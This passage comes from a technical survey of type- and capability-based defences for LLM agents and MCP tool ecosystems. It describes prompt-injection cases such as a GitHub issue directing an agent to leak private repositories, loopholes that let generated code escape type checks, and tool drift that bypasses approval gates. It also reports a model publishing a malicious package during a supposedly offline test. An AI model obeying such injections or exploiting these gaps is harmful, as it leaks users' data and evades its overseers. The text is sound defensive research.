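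*Language-Based Agent Control* builds on this with ELBA, a Haskell library. The developer calls its main function, `agent`, with a prompt and a list of functions the model may use, and the surrounding program fixes the type of the result. ELBA prompts the model for a Haskell program, checks it against that type and runs it if it passes. If it fails, ELBA returns the compiler's error to the model, which tries again. Suppose a user asks a public calculator that expects an `Int` to delete every file on the server and then compute a factorial. The model may write a program that does both, but the deletion has type `IO`, so the program doesn't have type `Int` and the compiler rejects it.

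Most agents need some effects. The main example is an agent that writes a bibliography and may save only entries that come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The developer defines a new effect type, BibIO, and three functions that have it:

| Function | Takes | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| dblpSearch | A search phrase | A list of paper identifiers |
| dblpFetchBib | A paper identifier | A Trusted entry |
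| appendToBibFile | A Trusted entry | Nothing, but saves the entry to the file |

Trusted is an *abstract type*, meaning that the library hides its constructor, the function that would turn an ordinary value into a Trusted one. Generated code can read a Trusted entry, but it can obtain one only by calling dblpFetchBib. With BibIO as the required type, the compiler treats four possible programs as follows:

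| What the generated program does | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Saves an invented entry with writeFile | Rejected, because writeFile has type IO instead of BibIO |
| Passes the text of an invented entry to appendToBibFile | Rejected, because text is not a Trusted entry |
| Wraps the invented text in Trusted itself | Rejected, because the constructor is hidden |
| Fetches ten entries, sorts them by year and saves the earliest | Accepted |

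The fourth program shows the advantage of generated code over a fixed list of tools. A developer could also prevent invented entries by offering a single tool that fetches an entry and saves it, but then the model would have to compare the entries itself instead of sorting them with code. In a test with 100 topics, an ordinary agent with web search got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, and the ELBA agent in none of 925. The types don't ensure that the citations are relevant, and an error in DBLP would be copied into the file.

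The invoice assistant could use the same design. If pay_invoice accepts only a Trusted account number, and only the supplier register and a form the clerk fills in can produce one, no generated program can pay an account number copied from an email. The compiler then enforces this part of the company's first rule. The type doesn't track implicit flows, so an email could still influence which registered supplier the program pays.

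The clerk's approval could also have an abstract type, but a Haskell program can normally use the same value twice, so one approval could cover two payments. *Linear types* require a program to use a value exactly once, and *Language-Based Agent Control* suggests adding them to support single-use authorisations.

### Agents that start other agents

ELBA has no built-in agent loop. When a program needs the model to look at something before continuing, it calls agent again and puts what it has found in the new prompt. The bibliography agent might fetch one search result to see whether its keywords are sensible, then call agent to decide what to do next. Because this call sits inside a BibIO program, Haskell infers that its result must have type BibIO too. The parent can give the new agent a stricter type, such as Int, but not IO, for the same reason that it can't call writeFile.

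An agent's restrictions don't always apply to the sub-agents it gives work to. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a bug report about Goose, an open-source coding agent. A user had set the main session to ask for approval before using sensitive tools, but a sub-agent started in automatic mode and ran them without asking. In ELBA, a sub-agent could skip an approval only if its parent could skip it too.

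The guarantee takes the form of a theorem about adding agents to a language. Let traces(e) be the set of all sequences of observable tool calls that a program e can make. A *type system property* for a type t is a statement P about such sets that holds for every program of that type:

if e has type t, then P(traces(e)).

The theorem is that any property P guaranteed by the original language's type system still holds after the agent function is added. For BibIO, P could be that every saved entry came from DBLP. The proof replaces each call to agent with ordinary code that queries the model, checks the reply and runs it. The reply may contain further calls to agent, so the replacement is repeated level by level, up to a fixed limit on nesting. The result is a program in the original language with the same traces, so P already holds for it. The argument works for any program the model might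 return, including one that an attacker wrote.

The theorem only transfers existing guarantees, so somebody still has to show that BibIO has the property, which depends on the library. The theorem also requires the whole application, including the harness and its retry logic, to be written in the host language. If a Python script took ELBA's output and emailed it to a supplier, no Haskell type would restrict that email. Even the team's own experiments with AgentDojo rely on code outside Haskell, because the benchmark's tools are Python functions that ELBA calls in a separate process. The types there describe only the Haskell wrappers, so somebody has to trust the Python functions behind them.

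### Permissions as values

Few companies will rewrite a harness in Haskell. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a server that compiles and runs snippets of Scala 3 and checks only the code that the model writes. Agents reach it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to call tools on separate servers, so the harness can be in any language. But the guarantee covers less, because a model that also has an ordinary command line can act without going through TACIT. The operator has to remove that route by other means.

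Scala isn't a pure language, since any function may have effects. TACIT therefore tracks *capabilities*, program values without which code can't perform a given effect. A file handle is a capability, for example. Scala's experimental *capture checking* adds a *capture set* to a type, listing the capabilities that a value of that type may hold on to:

| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `String -> Int` | A function that holds no capability, and is therefore pure |
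| `String ->{f} Int` | A function that may use the capability f |
| `String => Int` | A function that may use any capability |

The compiler infers most capture sets. A function that writes its argument to the file f has f in its capture set, and the compiler rejects it wherever the program requires a pure function.

TACIT uses pure functions to protect secrets. It returns the contents of a protected file inside a container called Classified, whose main operation is

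```
def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The map operation applies a function to the hidden contents and puts the result in a new container. The arrow in `T -> U` means that the function must be pure. Suppose the ledger is a protected file and sending an email requires a network capability:

```
val ledger = readClassified("ledger.csv")
val total  = ledger.map(text => addUp(text))
ledger.map(text => sendEmail(supplier, text))
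```

The second line compiles, and `total` is a hidden number. The third line does not compile because its function uses the network. When the code prints `total`, the model sees only `Classified(****)`, while the clerk sees the real figure through a separate output channel.

If the assistant adds up the ledger, it can't email the sum to a supplier, because the sum stays in its container. It can't leak the balance through a branch either, because the program can compare the balance with €50,000 only inside map, where it can't send anything, and the result of the comparison is hidden too. TACIT needs no labels at run time for this. As with noninterference, though, the assistant can't tell a supplier whether the company can pay unless someone with permission to open the container releases the answer.

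Capture sets also limit how long a permission lasts. To use files, a program calls requestFileSystem with the name of a folder and a block of code, and the block receives a capability for that folder. If the block returns a function that would read a file later, the function's type includes the capability, so the compiler rejects the program.

In TACIT's published interface, generated code names the folder it wants to open. The types don't restrict that choice, so any limit has to come from a check inside requestFileSystem when the program runs. The same capability covers reading, writing and deleting, so an assistant that opens the register's folder to look up an account could delete the register without a type error.

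ELBA's file library also leaves a similar check to run time. A program needs a Path value for each file it touches and can derive new paths only from one it already has. The compiler rejects a plain text path such as /etc/passwd. But whether a derived path stays inside the permitted folder depends on symbolic links, so the library resolves them at run time. In both systems, the types ensure that file access goes through the library, and the library checks whether access to the particular file is allowed.

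### Capability completeness

Odersky and colleagues list three properties that the agent's language must have:

- *Capability safety*: a program can't forge a capability or hide the fact that it needs one.
- *Capability completeness*: capabilities control every effect that matters for safety, apart from effects that the runtime can contain.
- *Local purity*: a type can require part of a program to use only certain capabilities, or none.

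The compiler enforces capability safety and local purity, but it assumes capability completeness, which is the coverage condition applied to a library. It can verify that a function uses no capability beyond those in its type, but it can't detect an effect that a library function's type omits. For example, if the developer of the invoice assistant gives `pay_invoice`, which sends a message to a bank, a type without a capability, the compiler treats a payment as a pure computation and allows it inside `map`.

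Something like this seems to have happened in TACIT's version of the AgentDojo banking tasks. The function sendMoney has no capability in its listed type. According to the model's instructions, side effects inside map happen immediately, and the model should put such actions exactly where it wants them. So generated code could apparently read a hidden bill, extract an account number and send money to it, all inside map. This makes it possible to complete tasks such as paying a bill from a file, but the company's policy forbids taking the account number from the file. The compiler accepts the program because sendMoney's type doesn't declare its effect.

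Calls to language models raise the same problem. TACIT's chat function sends text to a model and needs no capability, so `ledger.map(text => chat(text))` compiles. TACIT allows this deliberately, so that the assistant can summarise secret documents without showing them to the hosted model that writes the code. The result is also Classified. The operator should connect chat to a trusted model on the company's own computers, but chat has the same type whichever model the operator connects. If that model is a hosted service, the supposedly pure function passed to `map` sends the ledger to an outside company. Odersky and colleagues state that the infrastructure must also guarantee that the trusted model keeps nothing from one query to the next.

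ELBA's agent function has a similar gap, since a call to it can have type Int even though it sends a prompt to a language model. The traces in ELBA's theorem contain only tool calls, so this disclosure doesn't appear in them.

The library is at least small enough to review for such mistakes. TACIT's reusable part is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and the typed descriptions of the tools for one benchmark domain take a few hundred more. A reviewer can check once whether each function's type shows everything the function does, and doesn't have to repeat this check for the generated programs.

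### Closing the loopholes in the language

The argument so far assumes that types accurately describe what code can do, but practical languages include ways around their own type systems. Haskell's unsafePerformIO performs any input or output inside an expression that looks pure. A generated calculator could use it to delete files and still have type Int. Scala has reflection and casts, which make the compiler treat a value as having another type. Either can remove a capability from a type.

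Haskell and Scala each have a restricted version for untrusted code. *Safe Haskell*, which a developer turns on with a compiler option, excludes unsafePerformIO and similar features. Scala's *safe mode*, which TACIT turns on for all generated code, forbids unchecked casts, reflection and the modules meant for bypassing capture checking. It also limits generated code to safe libraries, including the part of the standard library that the compiler's developers have marked as safe.

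Libraries sometimes need forbidden features for harmless reasons. For example, a cache stores a function's results so that the program doesn't compute them twice. The cache changes a hidden variable, which safe mode would normally reject, but the change makes no visible difference if the function always returns the same result for the same input. A programmer who has verified this can mark the cache `@assumeSafe`, and the compiler then accepts it without further checks. Each such mark adds code to the trusted computing base. If the programmer is wrong, generated code may gain an effect that no type shows.

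Odersky and various co-authors had already produced machine-checked soundness proofs for the core type systems behind capture checking. Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode as a whole still needs a proof that it provides capability safety and local purity. Until then, the guarantee depends partly on the design and testing of a compiler far larger than TACIT's library. Anderson's third requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to analyse completely, is hard to meet for a modern compiler.

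Safe mode doesn't exclude everything that could leak a secret. For example, a program can stop with an error message that contains part of the ledger, and errors such as division by zero can occur almost anywhere. At run time, TACIT turns exceptions into ordinary failure values, which a program can keep in a Classified container. In the AgentDojo version, an error inside map produces no visible message. The model can't detect that its code failed, so its instructions recommend returning explanatory text instead.

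TACIT is not designed to prevent leaks through timing. It also lets generated code start external programs from an approved list, and Scala's types cannot constrain what those programs do.

### The surrounding code as a list of permissions

An agent with too many permissions can do harm even when every loophole is closed. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives each request to the model its own permissions by placing the request inside an ordinary Scala program. The developer writes `agent[T](task)` where the program needs a value of type T. When execution reaches that point, the model writes code for the task, and LACUNA compiles the code as if the developer had typed it there. The code can use only the variables and functions visible at that point.

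For the invoice assistant, the developer could write one function that reads the inbox and returns a list of invoice numbers, and another that handles payments. If pay_invoice is visible only in the second function, code that the model writes while reading a hostile email can't call it, because the compiler reports that the name doesn't exist. Restricting the return type to a list of numbers also leaves little room for an injected instruction, as with the typed answers in FIDES.

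LACUNA accepts or rejects each piece of generated code as a whole. In one example, the model should subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new number, but its code subtracts 50 and then returns a sentence. Python would normally subtract the 50 before the wrong result caused a problem. LACUNA rejects the code before any of it runs, so the balance stays at 100 and the model can safely try again. Code that passes the compiler can still fail halfway, for instance if the bank's server stops responding after the first of two payments.

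LACUNA also makes TACIT's Classified container more flexible. In TACIT, the model has to write the function for map before the contents have been read. In LACUNA, that function can call agent with a trusted local model, which reads the contents and writes code to suit them. The compiler checks this new code in the same place, so the code must also be pure. For example, the hosted model can plan the analysis of a secret contract without reading it, while the local model reads the contract but cannot send it anywhere.

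To test the compiler without a model, Zhao and colleagues wrote roughly 400 pairs of surrounding code and generated code. Some were correct, and others contained mistakes agents commonly make. LACUNA gave the expected result for all of them. Such tests can find errors in the implementation but can't show that none remain.

These guarantees require both capture checking and safe mode. Without capture checking, LACUNA checks names and ordinary types but not capabilities. Without safe mode, generated code can use reflection or start a process without holding any capability. The developer also has to choose surrounding code that puts only the permissions the task needs in scope, since the compiler enforces the permissions in scope but doesn't work out which ones are needed.

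### Requests that never reach the world

A capability determines whether code may perform an effect, but the clerk's rule is also about order, because approval has to come before payment. ETAS, a language for agent programs, has types that describe order. It separates three events that most systems treat as one:

| Event | In the invoice assistant |
|---|---|
| Request | The program asks for a payment |
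| Handling | Local code answers the request in place of the bank, for example during a trial run |
| Commit | The host, the software that connects the program to the outside world, makes the payment |

Languages with effect types often let a developer install a *handler*, local code that answers a program's requests. During a trial run, a handler could answer every payment request with "done" and send no money. In most such languages, the handled payment disappears from the program's type because the request can no longer reach the outside world. A rule about the type would therefore miss a payment requested without approval, and the mistake would show up only when the company switched to the real bank.

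ETAS removes handled effects from the list of effects that can escape, but keeps them in a separate summary of requests. Tan and colleagues cite an incident that shows why simulated actions should follow the same rules as real ones. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic told its model Claude Mythos 5 that it was working in an offline simulation, but a configuration error had left the internet reachable. The model published a malicious package to the public Python package index, and the package affected outside users.

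The check works on patterns of requests. Write a for a request for the clerk's approval and p for a payment request. A program that asks for approval and pays only if the clerk agrees has the summary

a ; (1 ⊔ p),

where the semicolon means "then", ⊔ means "or" and 1 means no request. The rule that approval comes before payment permits the sequences

1 ⊔ a ; (a ⊔ p)\*,

where the star means any number of repetitions. The compiler compares the two patterns using an automaton, much as Agentproof combines a workflow graph with a rule. If every sequence in the summary is permitted, it has proved that the program follows the rule. If none is permitted, it rejects the program. If only some are, for example because one branch pays before asking, it keeps a monitor that refuses the first forbidden request at run time.

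ETAS can express that an approval came earlier, which Agentproof's rule language couldn't. But the permitted pattern also includes a ; p ; p ; p (one approval request followed by three payments), so one approval is enough for a batch of payments. The pattern also doesn't record the clerk's answer, so a program that asks for approval and then pays regardless has the summary a ; p, which follows the rule. ETAS leaves both problems to a separate check that the host runs before each commit, using the actual arguments and the history of the run.

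Tan and colleagues prove that the requests in any run occur in an order the program's summary permits, and that every commit is among the effects the program declared. They assume, rather than prove, that the host completely mediates every effect and, among other things, that its basic operations have no unreported effects.

The evidence for the compiler is limited so far. In tests on six short programs, the compiler accepted the two correct ones and rejected the four with deliberate mistakes, including a forbidden write that a handler had intercepted. In ten scripted scenarios with Nomo, a coding agent written in ETAS, four runs finished and six stopped where they should have. The scripts supplied all of the model's replies, so these scenarios didn't test the system against an attacker. The compiler also doesn't use exactly the analysis in the proofs. It rejected the intercepted write, whereas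 the formal analysis could have left it to a monitor.

### Tests with hostile input

Ordinary prompt injections tell us little about ELBA, because current models resist them anyway. AgentDojo's tasks for the messaging service Slack combine 21 user requests with five injected goals, making 105 pairs, and four recent models resisted every attack even with ELBA's policies switched off. The team therefore forced the attacks to get through. In ELBA, a sub-agent reads each piece of outside data, and its prompt contains both a task and the data. Whenever the data contained an injection, the modified ELBA deleted the task, leaving the attacker's text as the whole prompt. The table gives results for seven rounds of the 105 pairs:

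| Model | Injections resisted, no policy | Tasks completed, no policy | Injections resisted, with policy | Tasks completed, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 of 735 | 523 | 735 of 735 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 of 735 | 557 | 735 of 735 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 of 735 | 558 | 735 of 735 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 of 735 | 494 | 735 of 735 | 294 |

AgentDojo's scoring counted 29 of the 2,940 runs with a policy as successful attacks because the agent had opened a fixed web address. The team reviewed all 29 by hand and found that none had leaked data or broken a rule.

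This is better evidence than an ordinary benchmark score, since it doesn't depend on the model noticing the attack. However, it mainly tests run-time checks rather than compile-time ones. The policy used LIO, an existing Haskell library that joins labels while the program runs, much as FIDES does. The types ensured that generated code could reach Slack only through LIO, whose run-time checks then refused the forbidden calls. The five injected goals also came from the benchmark, so nobody was searching for weaknesses in the policy.

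The agents completed 294 to 351 of the 735 tasks with the policy and 494 to 558 without it, because the policy also refused legitimate actions. On the same tasks without forced attacks, ELBA with its policy completed eight to ten of the 21 requests, compared with four to six for CaMeL.

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets. They combined 12 user tasks with ten injections and added 11 malicious requests, such as a message from a supposed administrator asking for passwords. Each model therefore had 131 trials with the Classified container and 131 without it. The table shows in how many trials no secret appeared in the agent's output:

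| Model | Injections, no container | Malicious requests, no container | All trials with the container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 of 120 | 9 of 11 | 131 of 131 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 117 of 120 | 3 of 11 | 131 of 131 |

The results in the last column follow from the types, so the trials mostly confirm that the implementation works. The trials tested only for secrets in the agent's output, not for harmful actions such as deleting files. The protection didn't make the agents less useful. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the user tasks with the container and 83.3% without it, partly because without the container it could see injections and often stopped to warn the user.

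AgentDojo scored one of 1,926 attacks on TACIT as successful. The agent had booked the right hotel but, as the policy allowed, quoted a review that recommended another one. LACUNA let through eight of 1,898 attacks. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the eight individually, but they note that an attacker can still misuse a capability that the task needs. If an assistant must be able to email suppliers, an attacker can get it to send a supplier the wrong email with code that passes the type check.

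### The cost of writing typed code

Two of the benchmarks compare typed code with ordinary tool calls when nobody is attacking. The benchmark τ²-bench simulates customer-service conversations, and SWE-bench Lite consists of 300 real software bugs. The last two columns give the percentage of tasks solved:

| System | Model | Benchmark | Tool calls | Typed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT | gpt-oss-120b | τ²-bench, airline | 43.8 | 45.2 |
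| TACIT | gpt-oss-120b | τ²-bench, retail | 53.3 | 57.0 |
| TACIT | MiniMax M2.5 | τ²-bench, airline | 58.4 | 61.0 |
| TACIT | MiniMax M2.5 | τ²-bench, retail | 75.1 | 77.5 |
| TACIT | DeepSeek V3.2 | τ²-bench, airline | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| TACIT | DeepSeek V3.2 | τ²-bench, retail | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| TACIT | MiniMax M2.5 | SWE-bench Lite | 43.3 | 41.7 |
| LACUNA | deepseek-v4-flash | τ²-bench, four domains | 90.0 | 76.0 |
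| LACUNA | gemini-3.1-flash-lite | τ²-bench, four domains | 33.2 | 29.1 |

With TACIT, writing Scala did not reduce performance on τ²-bench and reduced it very little on SWE-bench Lite. The τ²-bench tools returned ordinary data with no Classified containers, so these figures measure the effect of the language, not of a strict policy. LACUNA's result with deepseek-v4-flash is 14 percentage points lower than that of tool calling, though Zhao and colleagues describe the two as on par.

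The difference between the systems may come from how often the compiler rejects the generated code. In TACIT, at most 8% of snippets needed a correction, and compiling one took less than a second. LACUNA rejected 22% of the code that deepseek-v4-flash wrote for the retail tasks, where the code had to combine tool results with everything from earlier turns. With the weaker gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it rejected 3% in retail but 89% in the telecom domain. Rejected code never runs, so a model that writes poor Scala is no less safe, but it may complete few tasks.

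## Tools and code that appear while the agent runs

A compiler can check a generated program only against the library it has. If someone adds a tool to the library, or changes what an existing tool does, the earlier result no longer covers the whole agent. Every whole-program proof has this limit because it makes the *closed-world assumption* that no tools, code or sub-agents will ever run except those that existed at the time of the proof.

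The invoice assistant fits this assumption as long as it has five fixed tools. Suppose the company now connects it to an outside accounting service through MCP. The harness asks the service's server for its tools and receives a name, a description and an input schema (a formal description of the accepted arguments) for each. The model can call any of them at once, although no analyst has seen them. Other changes break the assumption too:

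| Change | Example | What the harness can observe |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The accounting service adds refund_supplier | A new entry in the tool list |
| Changed server | The service's record_invoice tool starts paying invoices as well | Nothing, if the name, description and schema stay the same |
| New skill | The clerk installs a package of instructions and scripts for tax returns | New files |
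| Generated code | The model writes a script for run_python | The script, before it runs |
| Sub-agent | The assistant starts another agent to chase late invoices | The request to start it |
| Edited workflow | A developer adds a shortcut to pay_invoice | The new graph |

Even a visible change can reach the harness late. Under the current protocol, a tool list comes with a period during which the client may treat it as fresh. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) describes this period as a hint. The server may change its tools before the period ends, and it doesn't have to offer change notifications.

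### How often tools change after approval

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the published versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address, and 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

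The 51.1% covers only servers with more than one version, so it overstates how quickly a typical server changes. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed fixed groups of servers and found that 11.9% of registry entries changed within 30 days. Neither study could measure changes to the tools themselves, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. In *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents with changing tools, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1% by the latest versions of the servers.

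Many of these changes give the agent new powers. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) compared input schemas across 604 releases of 39 servers and found 580 changes that kept every old call valid. Of these, 412 also let the agent send inputs it couldn't send before. In one, a tool for running commands on the user's computer gained an argument that selects the shell. A policy written for one shell doesn't cover what the same command may do in another.

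Some of the 412 changes were harmless, such as a new limit on the number of results. Ameur and colleagues confirmed that at least 76 added or widened an argument affecting what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the action runs. Most of these came from a few packages. They surveyed eight clients and scanners and found none that asks for approval again when a schema widens, though they couldn't determine whether two of them do.

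### Extending a proof one step at a time

A proof can survive changes if a checker examines each one first. Write G(S) for "in system S, every path to a listed effect passes through the policy check", and S ⊕ e for the system after extension e. Suppose that

- G(S₀) holds for the starting system S₀; and
- whenever G(S) holds and the checker accepts e, G(S ⊕ e) holds too.

If the harness installs only extensions that the checker accepts, every system it can reach is gated. The proof is by induction on the number of extensions. The starting system is gated, and each accepted extension preserves gating. The proof does not require knowing the extensions in advance.

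The check depends on the type of extension. The checker can accept a new MCP tool if the harness registers it behind the existing gate. It can rerun the graph search on an edited workflow and run a type checker on generated code. It can accept a sub-agent whose permissions are a subset of its parent's and whose calls go through the same gate. A skill's instructions only add text to the prompt, so they can't open a new path, but its scripts need the same check as generated code.

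For rules about disclosure, the checker must consider the new tool together with the existing ones. A tool that posts to a public forum is harmless if the agent handles only public data, but dangerous if the agent also reads the ledger. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project says in a post on tool annotations that the risk of searching email depends on the agent's other tools.

Ameur and colleagues apply the inductive argument to schemas. Let A(σ) be the combinations of security-relevant argument values that schema σ accepts. Their rule approves an update from σ to σ′ without asking the user only if A(σ′) ⊆ A(σ). After n such updates,

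A(σₙ) ⊆ … ⊆ A(σ₁) ⊆ A(σ₀),

so the newest schema allows nothing that the user didn't approve at the start. The proof checker Coq has verified this chain, but the Coq proof takes each inclusion as given. A separate program has to establish the inclusions, and Ameur and colleagues have tested that program without verifying it. On a synthetic benchmark, an earlier version silently accepted 27 of 330 widening changes. In most of the 27, the new schema dropped an argument that the old one had required or given a default, which left the server free to choose the value. The corrected version accepted none of the 330.

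### Code that arrives with a proof

Generated code is easier to check if its supplier attaches a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety rules. This idea, called *proof-carrying code*, dates from the 1990s. The proof may be hard to find, but the recipient can check it mechanically, and so has to trust only the checker and the rules.

Meijer's 2025 article *Guardians of the Agents* applies this idea to agents and compares it with the checks that Java and .NET perform on code before running it. Before any tool runs, the model writes a complete workflow in a restricted format, using a predefined set of tools. A verifier then checks the workflow against the policy. For example, it can use static taint analysis to reject any workflow that could put fetched emails into a message to an outside recipient.

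The verifier also needs an exact statement of the task. In Meijer's example, a user asks the agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and the model writes a plan that deletes every text file. If the specification says only that the two files must be gone afterwards, the plan satisfies it. The specification also needs a *frame condition*, which says what must stay the same:

files after = files before − {foo.txt, bar.txt}.

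Meijer adds a frame condition to the delete tool, under which files outside the requested pattern survive. That alone doesn't exclude the bad plan, because every text file matches the pattern in the plan. The task's specification has to protect the other files too. Likewise, the specification "these two invoices are paid" would permit the invoice assistant to pay every invoice in the inbox.

The article describes a design and reports no experiments. A later talk, *Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026), proposes using automatic solvers to check each plan against a company's formalised rules. In both approaches, the proof depends on the tools' specifications, so the set of tools is still fixed even though the plans are new each time.

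Microsoft's AIOracle construction also separates writing code from approving it. An AIOracle is an abstract model of an AI system, and a predicate φ defines which results are acceptable for a given prompt and context. The construction splits φ into φ₁ ∧ φ₂, where φ₁ might require a result to be harmless and φ₂ might require it to be helpful. A "creative" oracle writes code to satisfy φ₂, a "boring" oracle decides whether the code satisfies φ₁, and the system runs the code only if the boring oracle accepts it. The creative oracle has to write code with enough structure and documentation for the boring one to verify.

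By the accompanying theorem, if each oracle is reliable and secure for its own predicate, the combination is reliable and secure for both. But the boring oracle may be a language model, and harmlessness in general has no computable definition. In that case the guarantee depends on the boring oracle's own reliability and security, so that oracle joins the trusted computing base. The construction gives the same kind of guarantee as proof-carrying code only when φ₁ is a formal rule and an ordinary proof checker makes the final decision.

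### What undecidability rules out

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program ever makes an unapproved payment. Suppose a program P makes no payments, and we add an unapproved payment at the end. The new program makes that payment exactly when P finishes. An algorithm that could always decide whether a program makes an unapproved payment could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

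So no checker can accept every safe program, reject every unsafe one and always give an answer. A checker can still be sound, meaning that it never accepts an unsafe program, if it also rejects some safe ones. The harness can also restrict programs to a language in which the search for a proof always ends, as with workflow graphs. Checking a finished proof always ends, even though searching for one may not.

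Inclusion between schemas is undecidable in general, so the SchemaCaps program sometimes returns "unknown", in which case the rule fails closed by prompting the user. On the synthetic benchmark, the rule prompted the user for 46% of the changes that widened nothing, though that share depends on how Ameur and colleagues generated the changes.

### A change with no extension event

The induction covers only changes that reach the checker. Suppose record_invoice saves an invoice in the accounting service, and the provider later changes it to pay the invoice too. The tool's name, description and schema stay the same, so the harness has nothing new to install and the checker never runs. The system has moved from S to some S′ that isn't S ⊕ e for any extension e the checker accepted, so the inductive step doesn't apply.

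After the change, every call to record_invoice still passes through the gate, but the gate approves it as a request to save a record, and the payment goes out without the clerk's approval. The theorem that every call passes through the gate still holds, but it no longer guarantees that the clerk approves every payment.

To draw conclusions about a tool's effects from its schema, Ameur and colleagues must assume that the server's effects never exceed what the approved arguments permit. They call this assumption fidelity. When they changed a tool's behaviour but left its schema the same, the attack succeeded against every rule they tested, including pinning.

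In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often tools change their behaviour while the server's version stays the same. They sent the same requests to 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses, three of them after a reinstall of the same versions. The changes may not have been harmful, but they show that keeping the same version doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. A digital signature doesn't guarantee it either, because it proves who published the code but not what the code does, as Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*. With a remote service, the company never receives the code.

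### Pinning, re-verifying or assuming the worst

The strictest response is to freeze the tool set. The harness records a hash of each tool definition and package, and refuses anything that doesn't match until someone approves it. For local tools whose code and dependencies are all pinned, this restores the closed world. The main cost is the number of approvals. Ameur and colleagues counted them for existing tools across 565 pairs of successive releases:

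| When the rule asks for approval | Requests for approval | Widening changes accepted silently (of 412) |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the schema, description or other metadata | 2,004 | 0 |
| Any change to the input schema | 1,197 | 0 |
| Any change that might widen the schema (SchemaCaps) | 645 | 0 |
| Only changes that break old calls | 617 | 412 |

A frozen set of tools also shrinks over time. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, the share of remote servers that still worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. Pinned local packages keep running but miss security fixes.

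Re-verifying at each change requires fewer approvals. SchemaCaps requires about as many as a rule that checks only for broken calls, and it requires them for the changes that matter for security. It usually decides in about 22 milliseconds, but its slowest decision took 10.5 seconds.

Schema checks can't detect changed behaviour, so Chen and colleagues test the behaviour directly. ProbeID records a tool's answers to a set of requests when the company first approves it, then later repeats a secret sample of those requests and compares the answers. In one experiment with ten altered tools, exact comparison of 64 answers caught eight every time. The other two always passed because no request in the set triggered the difference. ProbeID also can't detect a tool that copies the company's data elsewhere and returns the usual answer, and a server can change its behaviour just after a test. For a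 tool like pay_invoice, each probe would make a real payment unless the bank offers a test account. Probing is a good way to find drift, but it can't replace the missing inductive step.

The harness can instead apply a worst-case policy to any unknown tool. It then sends an unknown server only public data, treats the server's answers as untrusted and refuses every consequential call. MCP's defaults are similarly cautious, since a tool without annotations counts as possibly destructive and in contact with the outside world. A server can declare its tools read-only, but under the protocol, clients must not rely on this hint if the server is untrusted.

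The worst-case policy is the only one of the three responses that still works when a remote server changes unannounced, because it doesn't rely on the server behaving well. But if an unknown server has its own access to the company's bank account, any call to it could trigger a payment, so the harness would have to refuse every call. The assistant could use a currency converter under this policy but not the accounting service. In practice, a company would probably pin its local tools, re-verify announced changes and keep the worst-case policy for remote servers it can't hold to a contract.

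### Labels across MCP servers

An agent connected to several servers can carry data from one to another, even if every server works as intended. *MCPHunt* (2026) ran five models on tasks that combined servers, and data crossed a boundary in violation of the policy in 11.5–41.3% of runs, depending on the model. As of March 2026, MCP had no standard labels to prevent this, though GitHub and OpenAI had drafted a proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations.

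*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, a system that puts a gateway between the agent and all its servers. An administrator or developer marks each tool's sources and destinations as high or low in confidentiality, and the gateway keeps one label for the whole session. A case study uses a real attack in which a public GitHub issue contained instructions for an agent to copy data from private repositories into a public one. After the agent has read the public issue, SAMOS blocks it from reading a private repository.

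One label per tool is often too coarse. The GitHub tool that fetches files can read both public and private repositories, so Ntousakis suggests either splitting it in two or having it report the confidentiality of each file. Those reports would have to be accurate, and SAMOS assumes that tools behave correctly. A person therefore has to label each new tool and relabel each tool that changes.

*PrISM* (2026) places a similar proxy in front of MCP servers but tracks integrity. On InjecAgent, a set of prompt-injection tests, it cut the worst-case success rate of attacks from 67.75% to 0.13%, but it also made the agent less able to work without a person.

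Labels can also disappear between servers. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) describes a runtime that checks labels when one tool passes data to another through a managed handle. By default, once the agent has read the data in full, the text is an ordinary unlabeled string that the agent can paste into another call. A stricter setting gives the agent only the handle, much as FIDES hides results in variables. *SafeFlow* (2026) tracks labels between cooperating agents, but an administrator must define the labels and their rules before deployment, so an unforeseen kind of data has no label of its own.

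A tool process that keeps running between calls can retain data that its labels don't cover. Aun and colleagues built a signed tool that reads scanned documents. It kept a salary sheet from one call and hid it in a later, authorised request to an outside service. Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which restricts the files and hosts a tool may reach, blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted host but let the hidden data through in every trial.

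Aun and colleagues' remedy, *germline execution*, starts each call from a process that has loaded the tool's code but has never held user data. The system makes disposable copies of this process, one for each group of recipients with the same permissions, and gives each copy only the data its recipients are allowed to see. Data that must persist between calls is labeled and kept outside the copies. They prove that what a tool sends to a destination doesn't depend on any item the destination isn't allowed to see. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the copies can't escape their confinement and that the company's labels are correct. It doesn't cover timing.

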